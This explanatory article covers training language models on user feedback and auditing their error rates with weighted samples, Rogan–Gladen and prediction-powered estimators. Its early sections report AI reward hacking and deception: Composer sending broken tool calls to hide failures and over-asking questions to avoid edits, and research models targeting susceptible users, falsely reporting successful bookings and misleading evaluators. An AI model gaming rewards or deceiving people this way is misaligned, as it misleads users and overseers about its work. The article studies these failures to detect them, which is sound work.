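Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The aggressive version began to say goodbye when nobody was leaving. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and the chatbot kept wishing them a good day. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a higher reward in a way the developer did not intend. For the most part, though, the answers just became more cheerful and stayed about the same length.

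The reward model predicted hearts very well. Its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly on hearts. However, it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so it would have misled a developer who used it to measure accuracy, even before they trained a model on it.

Heart reactions generally correlated with helpfulness, but training more strongly for hearts lowered the helpfulness score. This may be partly because training for hearts left less room to improve helpfulness. The score is also not an independent check, because it came from another reward model used in training. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that training on a reaction produces more of it, but weaker evidence about how much the answers got worse.

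### Composer and two ways around the reward

Cursor trains its own coding model, Composer, on its users' reactions. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects users' interactions with the current version, turns their responses into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the new version and releases it if the results are good enough.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. If the second figure is a relative change, a rate of dissatisfied follow-ups of 10% of turns would fall to about 9.7%. Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates or sample sizes, so it is hard to judge how precise these gains are. The new version's response delay was also 10.3% shorter, which could have pleased users even if the code was no better. Both measures are close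 to what the training rewards, so they are weak evidence of fewer errors.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards during training. The first involved tool calls, the requests an agent sends to other software to read a file or run a command. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to send an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, which kept the failure from counting against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they noticed the problem.

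Suppose an agent gets 900 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and users reject its output on 5% of the easy tasks and 60% of the hard ones.

| | Agent attempts every task | Agent breaks its tool call on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the denominator | 1,000 | 900 |
| Rejections | 105 | 45 |
| Rejection rate | 10.5% | 5% |
| Hard tasks done well enough to avoid rejection | 40 | 0 |

The rate halves although users are worse off. If the developer kept the broken calls in the denominator and counted each as a failure, the rate would be 14.5%.

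Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by responding with clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Clarifying questions are sometimes appropriate, but nothing in the reward discouraged their overuse, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor caught this by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

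Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users than in a simulation, but also less likely to go unnoticed. A model that exploits a flaw in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas people with work to finish will object, so each attempt exposes a flaw to fix. They also point out that it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it, so training on real users avoids the errors that come from simulating them.

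The argument is convincing for failures that users can see, such as an agent that keeps asking questions, because the annoyance this causes can become part of the reward. It is much less convincing for a security vulnerability that nobody notices. Jackson and colleagues say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want, but it didn't in either of Composer's evasions. In the one case where they explain how they found the problem, it was by monitoring the model's behaviour, not through complaints.

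### Targeting susceptible users

An average over all users can hide serious harm to a few. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on thumbs ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use or theft. The researchers designed some of these users to be gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and to reward it for encouraging them to give in. The others rewarded sound advice.

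Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from information about their character. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice, because this was the best way to get good ratings from both groups.

A developer could easily miss this problem. A random check of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none with the susceptible 2% of users (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13), and reviewers who did find one or two might take them for isolated mistakes. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model also scored no differently from the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

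Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm by having another model remove problematic conversations from the training data. This often helped, but it had a side effect when the chatbot tried to book travel and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so without the filter the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

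These experiments show what training can produce, but they don't measure how often it happens in real products. The researchers wrote the simulated users to reward harmful behaviour, and no real people took part. The models were also small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and are now old. The result about the 2% still matters for measurement, because the effect doesn't require most users to be easily fooled.

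### Training that makes errors harder to catch

If training lowers sensitivity, people should catch fewer errors in a model's answers afterwards. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model using a reward based on human judgements. The evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more when they were right.

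| Task | Change in approval | Wrong answers not accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model made for the task | +6.0 points | 59% | 35% |
| Reading, with a general reward model | +9.4 points | 53% | 30% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 70% | 52% |

Training barely improved correctness in any of the three cases, but evaluators approved more answers and accepted more of the wrong ones. In the reading task, the trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In the programming task, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The trained model wrote programs that were harder to read, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

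A later attempt to replicate part of the study casts doubt on how far this applies to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it had cut the reading passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check it against the text.

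They gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer model that could read them, and made some smaller changes. Training with the general reward model now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three cases and didn't repeat the experiment with human evaluators. They found less severe cuts in the programming task, where roughly a third of the problem descriptions were incomplete. A tight limit on program length may also have encouraged dense code. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers, and one of them, Carroll, also worked on the study of susceptible users. But they object that this experiment provides little evidence of how often this happens in standard training.

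Wen and colleagues told their critics that they had limited the reward model's information intentionally, because human judges often can't check everything. Many chatbot users are in that position because they ask about subjects where they don't know the answer, although judges in a well-run training programme generally are not. Together, the two studies suggest that training on judgements is safer when the judges can check the answer.

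### Learning from what a correction says

A thumbs-down shows only that an answer failed, while a correction may also show what was wrong with it. Two recent methods use that extra information.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the model itself to interpret the user's reply. In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. The method then shows the model the complaint together with the original request, and calculates how likely it would now be to write each word (more precisely, each token, which may be part of a word) of its first answer. The training signal for a word is:

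signal = log(probability with the user's reply ÷ probability without it)

If adding the user's complaint to the model's input lowers a word's probability from 60% to 6%, the training signal for that word is log(0.1), or about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely in similar situations. If the user's reply is unrelated to the answer, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing from it.

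The researchers trained the model Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected because they contained signs of feedback, and separately on 14,000 chosen at random.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | Selected chats | Random chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | General requests, judged by a model | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval | Instructions that a program can check | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
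| ArenaHard-v2 | Hard maths and coding requests | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 | Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, and some could be partly due to chance. But they come from ordinary conversations, without paid annotators or a reward model. The IFEval results are especially useful because they don't depend on anyone's taste. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on maths and coding.

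Wang and colleagues' method, DRIFT, starts from answers that users were dissatisfied with. It shows the current model the whole conversation, including the complaint, and asks for a better answer. It then trains the model to prefer the new answer to the old one, and repeats the process with the updated model. DRIFT doesn't check whether the new answer actually fixes the problem.

After two rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters had improved from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. Wang and colleagues report this as a 6.23% gain, which is relative to the starting score. On AlpacaEval2, the model's win rate rose by 8.95 percentage points, but by only 3 points when adjusted for answer length. Much of the unadjusted gain may therefore have come from longer answers, which model judges tend to favour.

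DRIFT also did much better than SPIN, which trains a model to imitate answers users liked. Two rounds of SPIN lowered the same model's WildBench score to 37.9. This doesn't prove that complaints are more useful than praise, because the answers SPIN imitated came from old versions of ChatGPT. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that training Qwen3-4B only to imitate the old answers in their selected chats lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

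Both methods give the model less incentive to hide errors than a reward for avoiding complaints does, because they teach it what the user wanted changed. But they can teach it the user's mistakes too. If a user wrongly insists that a lease sets the deposit at $900, the model may learn to write $900. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to steer a model towards harmful behaviour. With either method, the model learns nothing from an error that the user doesn't object to.

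### Keeping one measure out of training

A developer who trains on user reactions should keep at least one measure of quality that is not used in training or in choosing between versions. The best candidate is an audit sample, a random sample of outputs that reviewers check against a written standard without seeing how users reacted.

A measure can influence a model without being used as a reward. Cursor tests new versions of Composer on CursorBench, which the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as the company's benchmark of real-world software engineering, and releases them only if their scores do not drop significantly. This safeguard is sensible and does not depend on users' reactions. But at one version every five hours, Cursor could make more than 30 of these decisions a week. Some versions will pass by luck, and over time this selection will favour changes that happen to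 suit the benchmark's tasks. A developer in this position needs separate tests for deciding what to release and for reporting quality.

The separate measure should be independent of the reward. If training rewards edits that users keep, the share of code that survives for a week is too closely related to the reward. Holding back some users' ratings from training is not enough either. It would show whether the model had merely learned the habits of particular people, but the held-back users may enjoy flattery as much as everyone else.

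An independent measure can still miss a problem it doesn't test for. OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good because none tested for sycophancy. Audits should test for the failures that training is most likely to encourage, such as agreement with a user's mistaken belief, and should sample extra conversations with users who may be vulnerable. It also helps to track how often the model edits code, asks questions, sends broken tool calls or says goodbye, and to read the outputs when any of these rates changes suddenly.

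An audit loses its independence if the developer keeps adjusting the model until it passes. Drawing a new random sample for each audit prevents the developer from tuning the model to particular examples. But polished errors can still fool the reviewers, so they need the time, expertise and source documents to check what users can't.

Suppose training lowers the rejection rate from 7.7% to 6.7%, but audits before and after both find that 10% of outputs are wrong. If users now reject 40% of the wrong outputs in the audit sample instead of 50%, the entire drop in the rejection rate comes from errors that they no longer catch or report.

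## Estimating the error rate and comparing versions

A developer can estimate an error rate by having reviewers check a sample of outputs that users rejected and outputs that they did not reject. The sample needs both because the outputs users did not reject usually make up most of the traffic and may contain more errors in total than the rejected ones.

### Drawing and checking an audit sample

The developer first writes down what counts as an error and which outputs the estimate will cover, such as every answer the product gave in one week. Both decisions should come before anyone looks at the outputs, because a developer who changes the definition later can use it to change the result.

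The next step is to split the outputs into rejected and unrejected groups and draw a random sample from each. The samples should include abandoned sessions and conversations that ended after one answer. Leaving them out would bring back the selection bias that the audit is meant to remove.

Reviewers then judge each output against the definition, without seeing the user's reaction. If they can't settle some cases, the developer can calculate the error rate twice, counting those outputs first as right and then as wrong.

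Suppose users rejected 600 of 10,000 outputs, and reviewers checked 300 of the rejected outputs and 700 of the others.

| | Rejected | Not rejected | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |
| Audited | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Wrong among those audited | 150 (50%) | 35 (5%) | |
| Estimated total wrong | 300 | 470 | 770 |

The error rate is the average of the two percentages, weighted by the size of each group:

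e = 0.06 × 0.50 + 0.94 × 0.05 = 7.7%

Dividing the 185 errors by the 1,000 audited outputs would give 18.5%, more than twice the right figure, because reviewers checked half of the rejected outputs but only 7% of the others. The developer chose the outputs at random, so the estimate doesn't depend on who was willing to respond, as one from volunteered ratings would.

The table also lets us calculate the two rates that we could not get from the rejection count alone. Sensitivity s is 300 out of the 770 wrong outputs, or about 39%, and the false-rejection rate f is 300 out of the 9,230 outputs that were not wrong, or about 3.3%.

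### How precise the estimate is

Another random sample would have given a slightly different answer. The standard error, which measures this variation, is the square root of the two groups' variances added together:

standard error = √(0.06² × 0.50 × 0.50 / 300 + 0.94² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 700) ≈ 0.8 percentage points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 6.1% to 9.3%. About 95% of the variance comes from the outputs that users didn't reject, although reviewers checked more than twice as many of these as rejected outputs. Auditing 130 rejected outputs and 870 others would narrow the interval slightly but make the figure for rejected outputs less precise. Sensitivity is already uncertain, with an interval of roughly 31% to 47%.

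This formula fails when reviewers find very few errors. If they had found none among the 700 outputs that users let pass, the formula would treat that group's error rate as exactly zero. A rate of up to about 0.4% could plausibly produce the same result (by the rule of thumb of 3 divided by the sample size). Standard statistical software includes intervals that handle small counts better.

The interval also does not account for reviewers' mistakes. If they miss a fifth of the errors and raise no false alarms, an audited rate of 7.7% means a true rate of about 9.6%. Having a second reviewer check some of the outputs helps find these mistakes, but both reviewers can miss the same well-hidden error.

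### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Audits are expensive, so a developer may want to reuse the old sensitivity and false-rejection rate when a new version comes out. Solving the earlier formula, r = e·s + (1 − e)·f, for the error rate gives:

e = (r − f) / (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. With the audit's figures, it gives (6.0 − 3.25) / (38.96 − 3.25), or about 7.7%, which matches the original answer.

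Suppose the next version has a rejection rate of 4.5%. The table shows its error rate under different assumptions about how users react to it.

| Assumption about the new version | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity and false-rejection rate unchanged | 3.5% |
| Sensitivity down from 39% to 20% | 7.5% |
| False-rejection rate down from 3.3% to 2% | 6.8% |

The new version may have less than half as many errors as the old one, or nearly as many. We can't tell which from the rejection rate, so the new version needs its own audit.

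A confidence interval doesn't solve this problem, because it accounts for sampling error but not for a change in how users behave. After allowing for sampling error in the old audit and in both rejection rates, the interval around 3.5% runs from about 1.8% to 5.2%. If sensitivity has fallen to 20%, the true rate is well outside that interval.

The estimator is also unstable when s and f are close together, because it divides by s − f. That difference is 0.36 here, which multiplies any mistake in the rejection rate by 2.8. If the sensitivity were 20%, close to the share of failed chats in which Potts and Sudhof found a visible reaction, the multiplier would be 6.

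The estimated error rate can be negative, which is impossible for a true error rate. For example, a rejection rate of 3%, just below the old false-rejection rate, would give an error rate of −0.7%. A developer should not round a negative rate up to zero and publish it. The negative rate may be due to chance, but it may also mean that users now reject fewer good outputs than they did during the audit.

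### Combining a small audit with cheap labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses many cheap labels to make a small audit more precise. The cheap labels can come from an annotator model that marks every output as right or wrong. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general formula, which for an error rate amounts to:

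e = share wrong in the audit + λ × (share flagged outside the audit − share flagged in the audit)

The number λ sets the weight of the annotator's labels. If the annotator flags a larger share of the unaudited outputs than of the audited ones, the audited sample is probably slightly easy by chance, so the formula raises the estimate.

The annotator doesn't have to be accurate or unbiased. If it flags twice as many outputs as it should, it does so both inside and outside the audit. Because the audit is a random sample, the shares flagged inside and outside it are equal on average, so the difference between them doesn't bias the estimate.

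Suppose reviewers audit 1,000 of 10,000 outputs at random and find 80 wrong. The annotator flagged 60 of those 80 and 50 of the 920 correct ones, which is 11% of the audit sample. It flagged 12% of the other 9,000 outputs.

| Weight λ | Estimated error rate | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (audit only) | 8.0% | 1.7 points |
| 0.5 | 8.5% | 1.4 points |
| 1 | 9.0% | 1.8 points |

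With λ at 0.5, the annotator's labels improve the estimate about as much as auditing almost 500 more outputs would. With λ at 1, they make it slightly less precise than the audit alone, because the annotator makes too many mistakes for its labels to be weighted so heavily. A refinement called PPI++ sets λ to minimize the variance, so useless labels get a weight near zero and do little harm.

User rejections can also be used in place of an annotator model's labels. In the first example, 50% of rejected outputs and 5% of other outputs were wrong, so the best weight for rejections is about 0.45, the difference between the two rates. The gain is modest. In a random audit of 1,000 outputs, knowing which ones users rejected would improve the estimate less than auditing another 200 outputs. An annotator model can help more if it detects errors that users don't reject.

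The Rogan–Gladen estimator is the same formula with a different weight. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that reusing one version's audit for another forces λ to equal 1 / (s − f). In the earlier example, λ is 2.8, so the estimate for the new version is 7.7% + 2.8 × (4.5% − 6.0%), or 3.5%. A 1.5-point drop in the rejection rate becomes an estimated 4.2-point drop in the error rate, and there are no audited outputs from the new version to check it against.

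### Using an annotator model as the auditor

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that if a model replaces the human reviewers completely, the uncorrected error rate can be too high or too low, depending on the true rate. In one of their examples, a model passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. The estimated error rate is then 16% when 10% of answers are wrong and 40% when half are wrong.

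Lee and colleagues correct for this with the Rogan–Gladen formula, using the annotator's error rates in place of the users'. People label a small set of outputs to measure those error rates, and the interval allows for uncertainty in both the small set and the large one. Lee and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The corrected intervals for six models' win rates contained the true figure in 95–99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

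If people have to label some outputs anyway, those labels can also estimate the error rate directly. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected annotator gives a more precise estimate than those labels do, assuming it can label unlimited outputs for free. If half of all outputs are wrong, the annotator must be right about 85% of the time on both right and wrong outputs. At an error rate of 7.7%, the same condition requires about 94% accuracy, because false alarms outnumber real errors when errors are rare. In 1,000 outputs with 77 errors, an annotator that is 90% accurate would catch 69 of the errors and wrongly flag 92 good outputs.

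None of the seven annotator models tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) also found limited agreement on this kind of task, with GPT-5.2 matching people's votes in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons. Preferences are partly a matter of taste, so a model may do better when it checks code or facts.

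Researchers disagree about which correction to use. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* found PPI++ more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator for yes-or-no labels. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because prediction-powered inference can be biased when the labelled set has a different error rate from the outputs under study. Reusing an old labelled set carries that risk, but drawing a fresh random audit from the outputs under study avoids it, so PPI++ is usually the better choice for the procedure described here.

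If an annotator's error rates are measured on one model and reused for another, the worse model can appear better. Fiedler compared two small models on biology questions with known answers, and Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows several methods' estimates of that difference when the model Mistral Large judged the answers.

| Method | Gemma 3's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
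|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labelled sets | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction gave a much worse result than no correction, and its interval showed no sign of a problem. Mistral Large barely distinguished Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones (s − f = 0.09) but did better with Qwen's (0.38). PPI++ correctly identified the better model but overstated its lead enough that the interval narrowly excluded the true value.

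Fiedler recommends reporting s − f for each model, along with the difference between the two values and its interval. A large difference is a reason not to use the same correction for both models. A small difference does not guarantee that a shared correction will be accurate. On maths questions, the intervals for the difference included zero, but the shared correction still produced a clear gap between two models that were almost equally accurate.

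Newer methods still need stable labelling. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) studies audits in which a model helps the human reviewer, but its method relies on a representative sample and a verifier that behaves consistently, and its tests used multiple-choice questions. A model annotator may also miss the errors that matter here, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that models often overlook fixes that only a user's complaint made possible. For now, a model is best used to make a human audit more precise, not to replace it.

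### Comparing two versions

The fairest way to compare versions is to assign users to them at random during the same period. This balances the groups on traits a developer can measure, such as language and experience, and on traits nobody has recorded, such as patience. Each user should stay with one version, because someone who switches carries over expectations, habits and sometimes unfinished code, so a complaint about one version may be about the other.

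Random assignment also gives both versions the same mix of tasks at first. The mixes may differ later, because people who find a version capable may give it harder work and then reject more of its output. Comparing rates only on users' first requests avoids this, but it ignores most requests. Developers can also report rates separately for each type of task.

If random assignment isn't possible, the developer can weight both versions' rejection rates by the same task mix. Suppose users reject 20% of interface work and 5% of everything else with either version. If interface work makes up 20% of version A's traffic and 40% of version B's, the overall rates are 8% and 11%. Weighting interface work at 30% for both versions gives each a rate of 9.5%. This adjustment removes only differences that the task labels capture.

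Re-running old requests is another way to give both versions the same tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, describes how the company took conversations broadly representative of the previous model's traffic, had the new model write a new final answer to each, and automatically labelled the results for problems such as deception. No user saw the new answers, so this method can compare errors but not rejections. Any earlier answers in the conversations also still came from the old model.

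For its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI tested how realistic such reruns are by having GPT-5.5 rerun its own traffic. For misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT, the simulated and real rates typically differed by a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour found in 10 of every 100,000 real answers might appear in about 7 or 15 of every 100,000 simulated ones. OpenAI therefore compares simulations of the new and old models, which should cancel some of the distortion they share.

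Reruns also make an audit more precise, because some requests are hard for any model. Suppose reviewers check both versions' answers to the same 1,000 requests. Both versions are wrong on 40 requests, only A is wrong on another 40, and only B on another 20. Version B's error rate is 2 points lower, with an interval of 0.5 to 3.5 points. If the same error rates had come from two separate samples of 1,000 requests, the interval would have included zero.

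A new version's novelty can change its rejection rate for a few weeks. People may test it with unusual requests, overlook its faults while they are excited about it, or object because it does familiar things differently. Developers can reduce the problem by not telling users which version they have. They can detect it by running the test for more than a few days and plotting the difference between versions against the number of days since each user's first session. If the difference shrinks steadily, the early figure was probably misleading.

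**Clustering.** Outputs from the same user are not independent, because some people complain a lot and others hardly ever do. If each user contributes m outputs and the correlation between one user's reactions is ρ, the variance of the rejection rate rises by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 outputs per user and a correlation of 0.1 between outputs from the same user, clustering multiplies the variance of the estimated error rate by 2.9. Ten thousand outputs then give about as precise an estimate as 3,400 independent ones, and the confidence interval is 1.7 times as wide as it would be without clustering. Clustering matters less for an audit, since 1,000 audited outputs from 500 users include only about two per user.

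A cluster bootstrap handles this without a formula. The computer draws users at random with replacement, keeps all of each chosen user's outputs together, recalculates the rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting rates is the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resamples 82 scientific papers instead of users, 10,000 times. In each round, it also varies the measured error rates of its annotator model, GPT-5.4, and then applies the Rogan–Gladen formula, so the interval reflects both the differences between papers and the uncertainty about the annotator.

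### Reporting rejections beside audited errors

Suppose the developer audits the new version after all, with version A's figures taken from the first example.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate (of 10,000 outputs each) | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| Wrong among audited rejected outputs | 150 of 300 | 100 of 300 |
| Wrong among audited other outputs | 35 of 700 | 42 of 700 |
| Error rate | 7.7% | 7.2% |
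| Sensitivity | 39% | 21% |
| False-rejection rate | 3.3% | 3.2% |

The rejection rate fell by 1.5 points, with an interval of −2.6 to −0.4 after allowing for the clustering described above, so the fall is probably real. The error rate fell by about 0.5 points, but its interval is −2.8 to +1.8, so errors may have become more or less common. Anyone looking only at the rejection rate would have concluded that the model had improved by a quarter. According to the audit, most of the fall in the rejection rate came from users rejecting a smaller share of the wrong outputs.

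The audit can't detect small changes without a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 7.7% to 6.7%, reviewers would need to check about 10,000 outputs from each version. Rejection rates come from far more outputs, so a change of that size in the rejection rate can be detected within days. The two measures are therefore best used together, with the rejection rate showing that something has changed and the audit testing whether the error rate has.

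### Complaints as an alarm

A rejection rate can help detect problems even when it is a poor estimate of the error rate. As long as users and tasks stay roughly the same from week to week, the rate only has to change when something goes wrong, and its level doesn't matter.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how users began reporting in early August 2025 that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic had trouble telling these reports from normal variation in feedback. By late August the reports were frequent and persistent enough that the company investigated and found three separate bugs in the systems that run the model.

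The first bug, introduced on 5 August, sent 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some had many, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

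Two more bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or obvious syntax errors into code. The other could make the model drop the most probable next word.

Anthropic's evaluations had missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Users' reports of specific changes then helped it identify the bugs.

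The alarm worked, but slowly, and a calculation suggests why. Suppose users normally reject 6% of outputs but reject 30% of outputs from the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall rejection rate rises only to 6.2%, an increase that a change in the day's tasks could easily cause. If 16% do, it rises to 9.8%.

Given enough requests, measuring each type of server separately would have shown rates of 30% and 6% from the beginning. Developers should therefore track rejection rates by server, app version and model as well as overall. They should also base the alarm threshold on the usual variation between days, because a formula based only on the number of outputs would cause false alarms on ordinary busy days such as Mondays.

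Even a clear rise in complaints doesn't show what caused it. Negative reports jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to the routine change it had made that day. Each bug also had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reported deterioration looked random.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case from spring 2026. At first, neither staff use nor the company's evaluations reproduced the problems that users described. Anthropic eventually traced them to three changes, including an instruction to keep final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more detail. The instruction had passed weeks of internal testing, but Anthropic removed it after one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop.

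These cases are good evidence that complaints can reveal regressions that evaluations miss. They don't show how often complaints are false alarms, because companies rarely publish investigations that found nothing. A lack of complaints doesn't show that a model has no problems, either. Users reacted favourably to the sycophantic GPT-4o update in OpenAI's A/B tests, so monitoring rejections might have missed the problem.

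### User-flagged conversations as a test set

Developers can also test later models on conversations in which users reported errors. OpenAI does this with de-identified ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors.

| Comparison on flagged conversations | Individual claims | Whole responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 against GPT-5.2 | 33% less likely to be false | 18% less likely to contain an error |
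| GPT-5.5 against GPT-5.4 | 23% more likely to be correct | 3% less likely to contain an error |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* and the second from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The difference in wording matters because a 23% rise in the chance of being correct, taken literally, is possible only if GPT-5.4 got at least 19% of its claims wrong on this set. OpenAI may have meant that false claims fell by 23%.

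GPT-5.5's error rate fell less per response than per claim because it tends to make more claims per response. Suppose an older model makes 10 claims per answer and each has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the mistakes are independent, 40% of its answers contain at least one error (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A newer model that makes 12 claims per answer, each with a 4% chance of being wrong, makes a mistake in 39% of its answers. Each claim is a fifth less likely to be wrong, yet a user is almost as likely as before to receive an answer with an error. Developers should report error rates both per claim and per response.

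For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added a measure of whether the model repeats the error the user flagged. The largest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, made slightly fewer factual errors overall than GPT-5.5 but repeated flagged errors significantly less often. A model can avoid the flagged error and make a different one in the same answer, so the drop in repeated errors doesn't imply an equally large gain in accuracy.

A test set built from flagged answers contains questions that people actually asked and errors that bothered someone enough to report. A random sample of the same size might contain too few errors to be much help in fixing them. Reviewers should still check the flags, because some users will have "corrected" an answer that was right.

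But the set can't be used to estimate an overall error rate, and OpenAI states that it is not "a representative slice of all production traffic". It leaves out errors that nobody noticed or reported, and requests that the older model answered correctly. Suppose an older model makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs and users flag 20 of them. A new version makes 10 errors on those 20 requests and 95 on the other 980, up from 80. Errors on the test set fall by half, but total errors rise from 100 to 105.

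The choice of conversations can also favour a new model that is no better than the old one. If the developer picks requests that the old model got wrong, some of those failures will have been bad luck. A new model of equal ability would get some of the requests right, and the old model might too on a second attempt. Generating new responses from both models to the same requests removes the effect of luck, but the set still overrepresents the old model's particular weaknesses. A fairer comparison would include conversations that users flagged with each model, along with a random sample that nobody flagged.
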